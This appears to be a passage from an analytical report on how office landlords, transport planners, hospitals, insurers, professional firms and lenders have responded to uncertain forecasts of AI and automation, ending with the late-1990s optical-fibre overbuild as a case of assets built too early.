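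Brokers disagree about whether uncertainty is making leases shorter. Newmark advises tenants to ask for shorter terms, rights to expand or give back space, and some flexible space available at short notice. Technology tenants' leases, however, have become substantially longer, particularly among the largest companies, according to CBRE's *Evolving Workforces* (2026). Those are the companies most likely to grow because of AI, so their leases are weak evidence of what an insurer or an accountancy firm will do.

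### Why job losses need not empty offices at once

JLL's *Where AI is changing jobs and what it means for real estate* (July 2026) argued that AI will widen the gap between strong and weak buildings and cities more than it will shrink demand everywhere. Smithberg reported the argument that September in *AI Job Losses Won't Translate Directly Into Lower Office Demand*.

JLL argues that AI assists some workers, replaces others and creates new jobs, in proportions that differ between cities. In the worst of its four scenarios, AI removes 10 to 20% of jobs in cities that depend on back-office work, and demand for offices shrinks. In the best, AI creates more work than it destroys. The supply of good buildings can affect leasing more than job losses do. American technology employment fell 1.5% between 2025 and 2026, yet technology companies leased more offices, partly because good space was scarce.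 JLL also finds that many laboratories stand empty even though AI is speeding up drug research, because developers built too many during the pandemic.

San Francisco is JLL's main example of a city that is gaining despite its exposure to job losses. AI companies have taken nearly 30% of the space leased there since 2025. Olp (2026) concludes in *AI driving deep divergence across real estate markets* that a city's ability to adapt matters more than its exposure. San Francisco is an unusual city to generalize from, because the leading AI companies are based there and very few other cities could attract them.

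JLL's central claim, that job losses do not automatically reduce the demand for space, is also modest and easy to accept. But JLL itself expects long leases to delay the effect in the worst-hit cities, and a delay does not prevent the loss. If office leases last ten years and expire evenly, and every tenant takes 20% less space when its lease ends, occupied space falls by only 2% a year, reaching a 10% drop after five years. Remote work has shown a similar delay. In April 2026, six years after the pandemic began, Newmark found that a little under half of pre-pandemic leases had still not expired. A landlord therefore can't infer much about demand in 2031 from strong leasing in 2026.

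JLL tells investors that those who act before transaction data confirm the trend will win. Acting early can be right when good buildings are scarce, but JLL earns much more in fees when its clients buy, sell and lease than when they wait.

### How much office space will AI remove?

In an April report, Newmark estimated that the number of office jobs will grow by 0.3% between 2025 and 2030 in its central case, compared with 2.4% in a forecast without AI. It started from employers' estimates, collected by the World Economic Forum, of how many tasks AI would automate by 2030. It then ran 1,000 simulations, varying how quickly companies adopt AI, how many jobs disappear for each automated task, how much AI raises output and how much regulation slows AI down. Newmark assumed that each 1% rise in output adds 0.45% to employment and that each office worker occupies 192 square feet.

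A newer Newmark model, reported in early December, covers 50 cities separately. It projects that AI will reduce occupied office space by about 136 million square feet by 2030, and office jobs by about 608,000 (Kaufman, 2026, *AI Will Not Empty Every Office. It Will Empty the Cheap Seats*). AI reduces office jobs in 39 of the cities, increases them in seven and makes little difference in four. Houston and Dallas together lose about 26.5 million square feet. Columbia, South Carolina, loses the largest share of its office jobs, 7%, while San Jose gains 3.7%. The model treats high local wages as a sign that AI will assist workers instead of replacing them, so expensive cities do well partly because of this assumption.

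The figure of 136 million square feet seems to measure only the effect of AI, not the total change in office occupancy. It amounts to about 1.5 percentage points of occupancy, close to the 1.7-point gap between the April report's central case and its forecast without AI. Growth in population and business could offset some or all of this loss. The figure also depends on companies adopting only about a quarter of the automation available to them within five years. If the loss rose in proportion to adoption, a firm that expected companies to adopt half would plan for a loss of about 270 million square feet.

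CBRE's forecast in *Evolving Workforces* is much more cheerful, as its vacancy rates show beside those from Newmark's April report.

| | Recent vacancy | Central forecast | Worst AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newmark, for 2030 | 21.4% | 21.5% | 23.5% |
| CBRE, for 2031 | 18.3% | 14.5% | 18.7% |

The brokers CBRE and Newmark roughly agree about how much AI could raise office vacancy. In CBRE's worst case, every office worker it considers highly vulnerable, 5% of the total, loses their job, which adds 4.2 points to the 14.5% vacancy rate it otherwise expects. Newmark's worst case adds 3.6 points to its forecast without AI. CBRE calls the risk "slight" because vacancy in its worst case ends only 0.4 points above today's rate, but that comparison leaves out the fall in vacancy it otherwise expects. The two brokers disagree about how well the office market would do without AI, with CBRE counting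 on job growth, very little new construction and more work that people prefer to do in person.

Cushman & Wakefield (2026), a July study, gives probabilities, which are more useful to a landlord than a single forecast. It puts a 50% chance on gradual adoption of AI, 15% on rapid growth, 25% on an "AI bust" that brings a recession, and 5% on AI replacing workers so fast that demand for space stays weak for years. These add up to 95%, and the company's announcement does not explain the other 5%. On these estimates, landlords are five times as likely to be hurt by an AI bust as by AI replacing their tenants' staff.

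All these companies make money from a busy property market, which is a reason to be wary of their reassurances. But that incentive doesn't fully determine their forecasts, since Newmark is far gloomier than CBRE and earns its money the same way. Kaufman has a different incentive, because his company buys old office parks and gains if their owners become frightened enough to sell cheaply.

In a Newmark survey, 80% of tenants could not yet say how AI would affect their need for space over the next three years. Kaufman is watching lease renewals through 2027 and 2028 in districts with many back offices, to see whether tenants renew for less space. A landlord could use the same renewals as a trigger for deciding whether to refurbish, convert or sell a building.

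## How did road and transport planners respond?

Public planners read the same forecasts as garage developers, but they had to put their response in writing. In the United States, every urban area of more than 50,000 people has a *metropolitan planning organization* (MPO) to plan its transport. Congress created the system in 1962, mainly to coordinate the building of the interstate highways, and more than 400 MPOs now exist, according to McAslan, Kenney and colleagues (2024), in *Planning for uncertain transportation futures*. Local elected officials and the heads of transport agencies usually sit on their boards.

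Each MPO must write a regional plan that looks at least 20 years ahead, keep it within a realistic budget, and rewrite it every four or five years. A shorter programme lists the projects for the next four years, and only those projects can receive federal money. American agencies spend more than $90 billion of federal money and $200 billion of state and local money on transport projects each year, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Planning in the Age of Uncertainty*.

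New highway lanes and rail tunnels usually outlast the plan that funds them, so their value depends on AI timelines much as a garage's does. But while a garage owner knows that self-driving cars would reduce demand, road planners did not know whether the cars would increase or reduce the need for new lanes. Self-driving cars might travel closer together, which would fit more traffic into existing lanes. They might also encourage longer commutes and drive around empty, which would fill the lanes again.

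### From silence to a mention

Erick Guerra, a planning professor at the University of Pennsylvania, read the plans that the 25 largest metropolitan planning organizations had in place in spring 2014. Only Philadelphia's mentioned driverless cars, in a sidebar about how uncertain the technology was, according to Government Technology's *Ironically, Government Planners Don’t Have Plans for Autonomous Vehicles*.

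Guerra (2015), in *New Research*, also interviewed 15 planners, whom he promised anonymity. Nearly all knew self-driving technology well, and doubt was rarely their reason for leaving it out of official plans. He explained that the planners did not know when the cars would come or what the cars would do, and could not connect such large possible effects to the way their agencies chose projects. One planner called it "pondering the imponderable." Outside the official plans, Atlanta, San Francisco and Seattle had built early models of how self-driving cars might change traffic, and most of the planners had held focus groups or met experts.

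Mentions of autonomous vehicles then spread quickly. *Planning and Policy Directions for Autonomous Vehicles in Metropolitan Planning Organizations* (McAslan, Gabriele and Miller, 2021) covers the plans of 52 MPOs, including those for every metropolitan area of more than a million people. The researchers collected the plans in autumn 2018 and again a year later, and searched them for such mentions.

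| Plans in place | Plans studied | Mention self-driving cars | Include policies on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn 2018 | 52 | 31 | 7 |
| Autumn 2019 | 52 | 41 | 12 |

Most of the mentions committed the MPO to very little. Denver's planners promised to "closely monitor" the technology. Tucson's wrote that it could upend their assumptions and deserved more study, but that such study was outside the plan's scope. The mentions were also mostly hopeful. In *Emerging Approaches to Autonomous Vehicles in Transportation Policy and Planning*, the project report behind the article, Miller, Pendyala and colleagues (2020) counted 23 plans that expected safer roads and three that discussed possible dangers.

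The follow-up by McAslan and colleagues examined what MPOs had done as well as what they had written, and covered other new technologies such as ride-hailing. They picked the 35 MPOs that had written most on the subject, examined their documents from 2020 and interviewed staff at 17. They checked whether each MPO had done 15 things, from listing the technologies to running trials and evaluating the results. Atlanta and Buffalo had done all 15 and five others at least 13, but Austin and Washington, DC had done three or fewer. The MPOs were weakest at adapting when they learned something new. Since the study left out MPOs that had written less on the subject, the average large MPO had probably done less than those studied, though the evidence is now six years old.

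City governments responded no faster. *When the Autonomous Vehicles Come, Will Cities Be Ready for Them?* (Fink, 2019) describes a study by MIT researchers, who found that 36% of the 25 largest cities mentioned self-driving cars in their general plans. Most of the officials they surveyed in 120 cities were waiting for federal or state laws.

In 2016 Florida passed a law requiring its metropolitan planning organizations (MPOs) to consider what changes to infrastructure self-driving cars would need. That August, *Surveying Florida MPO Readiness to Incorporate Innovative Technologies* (Srinivasan, Lugo et al., 2016) reported that about a third of the state's MPOs mentioned the cars in their plans. The survey went to all 27 MPOs and received 21 responses, which covered 23 of them. Almost every respondent expected the cars to improve safety and mobility. But at least 19 of the 21 needed a way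 of dealing with the uncertainty, a set of plausible scenarios, a timeline for adoption and an estimate of the effect on travel, none of which the legislature had given them.

### Neglect, or a sound choice to wait?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accused metropolitan planning organizations (MPOs) of neglecting self-driving cars. It expected the cars to be on the market within ten years and probably to dominate travel within 20, and complained that planners were still proposing "obsolete technologies such as streetcars, light rail, and subways." A region that had cancelled a rail line because of this forecast would now have no line and too few robotaxis to replace it.

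Miller and colleagues argued more carefully that planners should prepare while they can still influence a technology, because it is hardest to manage once everyone uses it. They warned that metropolitan planning organizations might need two more rounds of plans, or eight years, to consider self-driving cars fully, and that most regions would see significant numbers of them by then. Counting from their 2019 sample, that would be 2027. The planners who waited have had more time than the critics expected. Waymo operates in 14 cities, only about a quarter of the number of regions in the study, and carries a very small share of traffic in most of them.

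Waiting also did little harm, because MPOs have to rewrite their plans anyway. An MPO that left self-driving cars out of its plan in 2014 has had about three chances to add them since. It gave up little by waiting, because nobody could tell it what to build. Fifteen of the 52 plans discussed infrastructure for the cars, but they differed on what that infrastructure was. Milwaukee's planners wrote that it was "difficult to predict how infrastructure investment should be adjusted".

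This justifies MPOs only in not spending money on self-driving cars. The same plans also paid for wider highways, which an agency cannot undo four years later. Planners use a model of future traffic to decide how wide to build, and if they leave self-driving cars out of it, they are in effect forecasting that the cars will make no difference during the life of the road. That forecast may be right, but few planners had examined it.

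In *When Autonomous Cars Take to the Road* (2015), Guerra suggested that planners could "perhaps redirect capital investments" from heavy, long-lived projects to shorter and more flexible ones. He expected fully autonomous cars on the streets within 20 years, but he also thought passenger travel might change slowly, since the average American car was over 11 years old. His advice therefore did not depend on an early date. Planners in Dallas–Fort Worth adopted a similar policy. They would maintain existing roads to a standard that suits self-driving cars before building new ones, and would consider automation and demand management as alternatives to extra lanes. If the cars never increase road capacity, the region can still add the lanes later, though drivers will have faced more congestion in the meantime.

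Waiting also works better if an agency knows what it is waiting for. Denver promised to monitor the technology but named no measurement that would make the region change a project. Srinivasan and colleagues recommended that Florida set "dates of decision", when it would decide whether to change its forecasting methods. Buffalo's planners went further and adopted an adaptive approach, in which they run trials, collect data and adjust their projects. Few other MPOs had anything similar, so for most of them it is hard to tell whether they chose to wait or never made a choice.

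### Spending ahead of the vehicles

By 2019, most of the 12 metropolitan planning organizations (MPOs) with policies on self-driving cars intended to invest in infrastructure for them. Some of their ideas depended on more assumptions about the cars than others.

Of the planners' responses, better lane markings relied on the fewest assumptions about self-driving cars. Las Vegas and Philadelphia planned smoother roads with clearer markings, which help a car's sensors. Signs and markings with high contrast and reflectivity are easier for the sensors to read, according to the National Academies' *Developing a Guide for Incorporating Uncertainty into Long-Range Transportation Planning* (2026). An agency that paints too early loses little, because human drivers can use clear markings too and paint wears off within a few years anyway.

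Installing roadside radios required much stronger assumptions, because they are useful only if enough cars carry matching equipment. The radios exchange messages with *connected vehicles*, which a person may still be driving. The early trials that Guerra found in Pittsburgh and San Diego focused on these vehicles. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio in the United States, had set aside a band of spectrum for this purpose in 1999, but carmakers fitted the radios to very few cars. In November 2020 the commission dropped the short-range standard that the early roadside radios used, gave more than half of the band to Wi-Fi and similar uses, and kept the rest for a newer system based on mobile-phone technology.

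A roadside radio built only for the old standard thus became a stranded asset, and even an exact forecast of when self-driving cars would arrive would not have helped an agency avoid buying it.

Some of the MPOs' other plans were less exposed to such a change. San Antonio wanted to lay optical fibre wherever it could, and fibre can carry data from traffic signals whatever kind of roadside radio is used. Dallas–Fort Worth's planners decided to look for data-sharing agreements before buying new hardware. An agreement with a navigation company costs much less than equipment at every junction, and an agency can let it lapse.

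Agencies can also spend a little early by testing the vehicles themselves. Hartford's planners supported a trial near universities, large employers or places with little parking, and St. Louis's planners encouraged self-driving shuttles that would take people to bus and rail stops. A trial is worth its cost if it teaches an agency something that changes a larger decision; otherwise, the agency has only built a small asset early. Miller and colleagues found that MPOs mostly lacked a way to revise their policies after a trial.

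### What the 2026 guide asks agencies to do

Planners have since received some of the help that Florida's MPOs asked for. The National Academies' *Incorporating Uncertainty into Long-Range Transportation Planning* (2026) is a guide for state transport departments and MPOs, based on two years of research. It lists vehicle automation, remote work, electric vehicles and public funding among the main uncertainties. It warns that agencies relying on inaccurate forecasts can end up with stranded assets or bottlenecks, and it advises planners to aim for a plan that is "robust in the face of many possible futures."

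One recommendation is to score each project under several futures. Planners in the San Francisco Bay Area did this for more than 90 projects, using three futures. New technologies are widespread in two of them, called "Clean and Green" and "Back to the Future", and more limited in the third, "Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes". The scores are benefit-cost ratios, so a project with a score above 1 is worth more than it costs. These four are among the examples that the National Academies give:

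| Project | Cost | Rising Tides | Clean and Green | Back to the Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rail crossing of the bay, commuter rail | $46.1 billion | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| New rail crossing of the bay, BART (Mission Street) | $36.2 billion | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| BART to Silicon Valley, phase 2 | $6.0 billion | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0.6 |
| BART gap closure, Millbrae to Silicon Valley | $40.4 billion | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |

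The $40.4 billion gap closure for BART, the region's metro system, fails in all three futures, so planners could reject it on these scores without agreeing on a forecast. The commuter rail crossing is harder to judge, because it returns twice its cost in two futures and loses money in the other. The table cannot show how much of that difference comes from technology, since "Rising Tides" also has less immigration, slower growth and lower federal funding.

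The guide lets an agency either average a project's scores or show them separately. Planners in Hampton Roads, Virginia, averaged theirs across four futures. This avoids the flaw of averages, but a simple average treats every future as equally likely. The commuter rail crossing's average of about 1.6 looks safe, but a board that saw only that number would not learn that the project loses money if growth is weak.

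Scenarios can also show that a decision does not depend on the forecast. Ohio's transport department estimated the state's transport funding needs by 2045 under four scenarios. The totals ranged from $174 billion, in a scenario of rapid innovation, to $194 billion, a difference of about 11%. Ohio's fuel tax was already too small to cover future costs, so legislators had reason to look for more money whichever scenario they expected.

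The Bay Area's traffic model needs about a day for each run, so testing 90 projects in three futures would have taken around nine months if the planners hadn't used cloud computing to do many runs at once. A small MPO may not have such a model or the staff to run it, and might do better to test only its largest projects. Sections of the guide were tried out in workshops with five agencies, which can show whether planners find it usable but not whether they will build better roads.

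The guide also tells agencies to identify each project's "on-ramps" and "off-ramps", the points where they can move it forward or pause it. For the plan as a whole, they should identify the trends it depends on, choose measures of those trends, set thresholds for action and make someone responsible for monitoring. Such a threshold is a *trigger*, an observable event that calls for a decision. Denver promised to monitor the technology but did not set any triggers.

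Suppose an MPO decides to review all its highway widenings once robotaxis drive 2% of the region's miles. If robotaxi mileage then grew by 50% a year, Waymo's recent rate in California, the robotaxi share would reach 10% in about four years, which is one planning cycle. An MPO that set a much higher threshold could find its next plan already out of date.

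## How did professional firms respond to forecasts of automation?

Transport planners could put off deciding about self-driving cars because they have to rewrite their plans every few years anyway. Hospitals have less room for error when they decide how many doctors to train. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, need about five years of hospital training after medical school in the United States. A hospital that cuts its training posts and later regrets it will therefore wait years for new radiologists.

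### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would outperform radiologists within five years. According to a trainee doctor writing in The New Republic, he then allowed that it might take ten years, a period that ended in 2026, but said there were already plenty of radiologists.

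Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction about software from his advice about training, which depended on much more. The advice was sound only if software read scans well, hospitals adopted it, and adoption reduced the need for radiologists, all by about the time a student who started in 2016 would have qualified. Anyone who stopped training because of Hinton's forecast was treating a date for what software could do as a date for when demand for radiologists would fall. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

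Hospitals mostly ignored the advice. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has about 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. By 2025 its radiology department was also using more than 250 AI models. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts that year, 4% more than the year before.

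Some students took the forecast more seriously. Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian medical students for a 2019 paper, and two-thirds expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists. About a sixth of those who would otherwise have put radiology first said worry about AI had changed their minds. The trainee in The New Republic also knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of these predictions.

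Radiologists who stayed in the profession have done well. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The job site Indeed listed more radiology vacancies in 2025 than five years earlier, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*). In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated in 2024 that the health service had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed.

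### Why hospitals still needed radiologists

Radiologists read scans, but they also advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs, teach, and carry out procedures. Dhanoa and colleagues timed radiologists in Vancouver for a 2013 paper and found that they spent only about 36% of their working time interpreting images. The study was small and covered one city, so any calculation based on it is rough. If AI halved the time spent reading, each radiologist would have 18% of the working day free, and a hospital with the same number of patients could manage with 18% fewer radiologists. But if the hospital's work grew by 2% a year, the extra patients would fill the free time in about ten years. If AI did all the reading, the same growth would take more than 22 years to fill the free time, and the hospital would probably cut jobs well before then.

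The number of scans has been growing. Radiologists interviewed by CNN attribute this to an ageing population and to doctors relying more on imaging for diagnosis. Faster reading can also increase demand, because doctors are more likely to order a scan if they can get the result the same afternoon. It is hard to say how much of the growth faster reading caused, because the population would have aged without AI.

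Hospitals also need someone to take responsibility for the result. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medicine, told Smithsonian Magazine that even a system more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that a human would not. A radiologist therefore has to check every reading, though nearly all will be right. Checking takes time, so the hospital saves less than the software's accuracy suggests. If it dropped the check, it would have to answer for the mistakes itself.

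### What following the advice would have cost

The Mayo Clinic would have about 35% fewer radiologists today if it had added none since 2016. Suppose a smaller hospital that normally takes two radiology trainees a year had stopped in 2017. The first two missing trainees would have qualified in 2021, after four years of radiology, and twelve would have qualified by the end of 2026. If half would have stayed, the hospital would now be six radiologists short. If each replacement costs a quarter more than the average salary, the hospital would pay about $860,000 extra a year. If it reopened the posts in 2027, the first new trainees would not qualify until 2031.

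If Hinton had been right, a hospital that kept training would have lost much less, because trainees do useful work while they learn. Most of the loss would have fallen on the young doctors, whose skills would have been worth less than they expected, so students have more reason than hospitals to worry about such forecasts. A single hospital could have stopped training and hired other hospitals' trainees, but if every hospital had done this, there would have been no trainees to hire.

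AI now does much more of the reading of medical images than it did in 2016. In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, researchers ran a trial with more than 100,000 women in which software picked out the low-risk images for a single reading. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The same software would save less work in American hospitals, which generally have only one radiologist read each mammogram. In 2022, European regulators approved a system that reports on normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved.

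Hinton's forecast about image reading therefore looks much better than his advice about training. Permission to leave more kinds of scan unchecked, along with insurers willing to cover the errors, would be a better trigger for a hospital to review its training posts than a new accuracy record. A radiology trainee who starts in 2027 will qualify in 2031, two years before the median date that Metaculus users gave for AGI, and will expect to work for decades afterwards.

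### Car insurers

Consultants gave car insurers a similar warning. In 2015 KPMG forecast that self-driving cars and other safety technology would cut accidents per vehicle by about 80% by 2040, and that personal car insurance could shrink to less than 40% of its size within 25 years. Two years later it forecast that the market would shrink by 71% by 2050. KPMG sells advice to insurers, but its reasoning was sound, since cars that crash less need less insurance. Waymo's record supports it so far. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had.

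The market has grown instead. American drivers paid about $190 billion for personal car insurance in 2015 and more than $300 billion in 2023, a rise of more than a fifth after inflation. This is partly because repairs became more expensive. Driver-assistance technology added to the expense, because a damaged bumper or windscreen may now contain sensors that a garage has to replace and recalibrate. The early stages of automation thus raised insurers' costs and premiums before full automation could reduce them.

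Insurers' profits were uneven during this growth. In 2022 they paid out about $112 in claims and expenses for every $100 of car premiums, and they returned to profit in 2024 only after raising prices steeply. Progressive, which stayed focused on car insurance, increased its premiums from $20.6 billion in 2015 to $74.4 billion in 2024, and its profit from $1.3 billion to $8.5 billion.

Allstate hedged more. In 2016 it set up Arity, which collects and sells driving data, and soon afterwards it paid $1.4 billion for SquareTrade, which sells protection plans for phones and appliances. People will buy those whether or not they drive. But in 2021 Allstate also paid about $4 billion for National General, a large car insurer, so it can't have expected the car insurance market to disappear soon.

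An insurer does not need to predict the date precisely, because most American car policies last only six months or a year. It can change its prices or stop selling in much less time than it would take to pay off a garage. An insurer that had left the market in 2016 because of KPMG's forecast would have given up ten years of business to avoid a loss that has not yet arrived. But KPMG's dates are still more than a decade away, so the forecast may yet prove right.

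### Law, accounting and consulting

Accounting and consulting firms have started to change their hiring. PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, promised in 2021 to add 100,000 jobs worldwide in five years. In November 2025 its global chairman, Mohamed Kande, told the BBC that PwC would miss the target and that the world had looked very different before AI. PwC had added about 69,000 jobs by then, and its headcount had fallen over the previous year. Its American firm planned to cut graduate hiring by about a third between 2025 and 2028.

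AI was not the only reason for PwC's smaller workforce. Demand for consulting had weakened after the pandemic, PwC was moving some work to cheaper countries, and it had lost clients in China because of a six-month ban there. PwC also sells advice on AI, so it benefits from presenting a smaller workforce as modern.

Junior consulting jobs were becoming scarcer before most firms used AI. The share of consulting vacancies open to people with three years' experience or less fell from 41% in 2018 to 26% in 2024, according to figures from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, cited in Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025). ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so generative AI can explain at most the later part of that fall.

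There is less evidence on law firms. American law graduates of 2024 had a record employment rate of 93.4%, but large firms had recruited most of their share of that class in 2022, before ChatGPT. The figure therefore provides almost no evidence of AI's effect on hiring, and the first classes that could show an effect are only now starting work.

Firms have also spent heavily on AI. In 2023, PwC's American firm announced a $1 billion investment over three years, and the consultancy Accenture announced one of $3 billion. Accenture took $5.9 billion of orders for generative AI work in its 2025 financial year, so much of its spending went into services it sells. Its return depends on when clients buy AI projects, and they can do so long before AI replaces consultants.

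Law firms have fewer ways to sell what they learn. Ropes & Gray, a large American firm, lets first-year lawyers count up to 400 hours of AI training and experiments towards their 1,900 billable hours. At an assumed rate of $700 an hour, the firm forgoes up to $280,000 of billing per lawyer, or less if it lacked the client work to fill those hours.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) judges such spending by comparing three choices: installing a system throughout the firm now, running a limited pilot, and waiting. In his model, a pilot is better than waiting only if it builds skills that are worth more than it costs and that remain useful after the next change of software. A law firm that learns how to check a machine-drafted contract can use that skill with any product, but one that learns a single product's menus may have to start again. Tewari works for an investment firm that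 backs AI companies, and his numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real firms.

A firm can reverse a cut in graduate hiring much more easily than it can get out of a lease, and law firms have continued to sign leases of more than 11 years. Suppose a firm with 1,000 staff hires 100 graduates a year and cuts that number by a third. After three years it will have up to 100 fewer people than planned, so up to a tenth of its desks may be empty. If it signed an 11-year lease just before the cut, it would still have to pay rent on those desks for another eight years.

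### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, helped to set up, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers attribute the gap mostly to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

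About half of the gap depends on the assumption that earlier growth would have continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that would exist if the earlier growth had continued. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the shortfall. Interest rates began rising in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so the timing of the fall cannot separate the effect of interest rates from that of AI.

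Vacancy data provide a little more evidence that AI is a cause. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of vacancies in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. This drop is small compared with the one in consulting since 2018.

Executives don't report much effect from AI either. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Around 70% of firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. They might not count a vacancy that their firm never advertised as an effect of AI, so the survey could miss some of the jobs that the Burning Glass researchers are looking for.

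*How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports Anthropic's scenarios for the American job market, which include the loss of one white-collar job in five within four years. On the Burning Glass count, that would be more than six million jobs, over four times the present gap. Anthropic sells the software that would replace these workers, and it described several levels of disruption rather than predicting one. A professional firm could track its graduate intake and its billed hours per junior to see which level it is heading for.

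### What lenders and shareholders expect

Bond prices are evidence from people with money at stake. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, studied 10,245 bonds from 800 American companies between 2021 and 2024. They used a measure, fixed before ChatGPT's release, of how much of each company's work generative AI could do or assist. They compared the companies' *credit spreads*, the extra interest lenders demand above the rate on government debt, before and after the release.

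Companies with more exposed workforces came to pay more to borrow than similar companies with less exposed ones. The gap was 6.2 to 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each standard deviation of exposure. Gandhi and colleagues usually quote the top of that range, but the figure was 6.2 when they removed month-by-month movements in the whole market. At 8 basis points, a company with $100 million of bonds pays an extra $80,000 a year. Spreads fell on average over the period, so some exposed companies missed out on cheaper borrowing.

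Shareholders reacted the other way, with monthly share returns after the release 0.55 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure. Gandhi and colleagues explain the difference with a real option over staff instead of buildings. AI let these companies choose whether to reorganise their work around it, but nobody yet knew what that would cost, whether it would succeed or how competitors would respond. If the reorganisation goes well, shareholders keep the gains and bondholders receive only the interest they were promised. If it goes badly enough, the company may fail to repay its bonds. Greater uncertainty can therefore make shares more valuable and bonds riskier.

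The explanation implies that lenders should worry most about companies already close to trouble, and the results fit. Gandhi and colleagues divided the companies in half by three measures of financial risk and estimated the extra spread in each half, in basis points per standard deviation of exposure:

| Measure of risk | Riskier half | Safer half |
|---|---|---|
| Credit rating | 13.3 | −2.4 |
| Swings in share price | 11.1 | −1.3 |
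| Distance from default | 15.1 | −2.9 |

None of the figures for the safer half is reliably different from zero, so financially strong companies paid no measurable penalty. Gandhi and colleagues also considered whether lenders expected AI to help rivals take these companies' customers, but then share prices should have fallen too, and they rose. The gap was still about 7 basis points when the researchers compared companies only with others in the same industry and month.

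The sample leaves out most of the firms discussed in this section. It excludes banks and insurers, and it misses most law firms and big accounting partnerships because they rarely issue bonds. The median company in it had assets of nearly $59 billion. A mid-sized law firm that borrows from a bank may face a different reaction, or none.

Lenders' caution might also have led exposed companies to invest less. Tewari cites a separate paper, by some of the same researchers, as finding that they did. The bond study reports that exposed companies issued less new debt, which doesn't show that they invested less, because a company can pay for the same investment out of profits.

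The extra interest matters much less than the uncertainty over dates. Raising the garage developer's discount rate by 8 basis points, from 8% to 8.08%, would cut the garage's NPV over 50 years by about $0.2 million, while the NPV would fall by more than $7 million if drivers stopped coming after 15 years.

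## What happens to assets built for demand that comes late?

Lenders have lost billions in other industries by financing assets too early, but they charge AI-exposed companies only a few hundredths of a percentage point in extra interest. Around 2000, investors financed far more optical fibre than Internet traffic could fill. In 1983, a group of utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two nuclear plants it never finished. American utilities are now deciding how much to build for AI data centres, and that demand could also come late.

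### Optical fibre

In the late 1990s, telephone companies and start-ups laid fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the Atlantic. Many of them believed that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The TaoSecurity blog post *Words Matter* (2003) points out that the US Commerce Department printed that figure in a 1998 report on the strength of a single phone interview. Business Week and a former head of the telecoms regulator gave similar figures, but *Internet growth myths* (Odlyzko) found no hard data behind them. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year.

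Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold in four years, while traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold. Forecasters also applied the Internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network, although the Internet took up only about 10% of it at the end of 1997. Phone calls took up 45% and were growing 10% a year, and private lines for businesses took up the other 45% and were growing 40% a year. Total demand grew about fourfold by the end of 2001, as anyone who projected the three kinds of traffic separately would have expected.

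Over those four years fibre miles rose fivefold, which alone would have been only slightly too much. But engineers also found ways to send about 100 times as much data through each fibre, so the network's potential capacity rose about 500-fold. Most of the glut came from better equipment, so someone with a perfect forecast of traffic would not have foreseen it. A utility building for data centres runs a similar risk, because more efficient chips or software could do the same work with less electricity.

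Investors lost heavily when they realised how much capacity stood idle. The company 360networks spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that later sold for $18 million, according to slides from the University of Minnesota (2005). In mid-2003 the cable could carry nearly three times the average transatlantic Internet traffic. To cover running costs of $10 million a year and earn 8% on its investment over 20 years, the new owner needed revenue of about $12 million a year, while the builder would have needed about $97 million.

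The cable's buyer renamed it Hibernia Atlantic and sold capacity on it for years. In 2017 the telecoms company GTT paid about $590 million for the business, which by then had a second transatlantic cable. Owners also put much of the spare fibre on land into use as traffic grew. If traffic doubled every year and nobody added capacity, demand would take about seven years to catch up with a 125-fold surplus. Internet users benefited from the overbuilding, but the people who paid for the cables mostly gained little from it.

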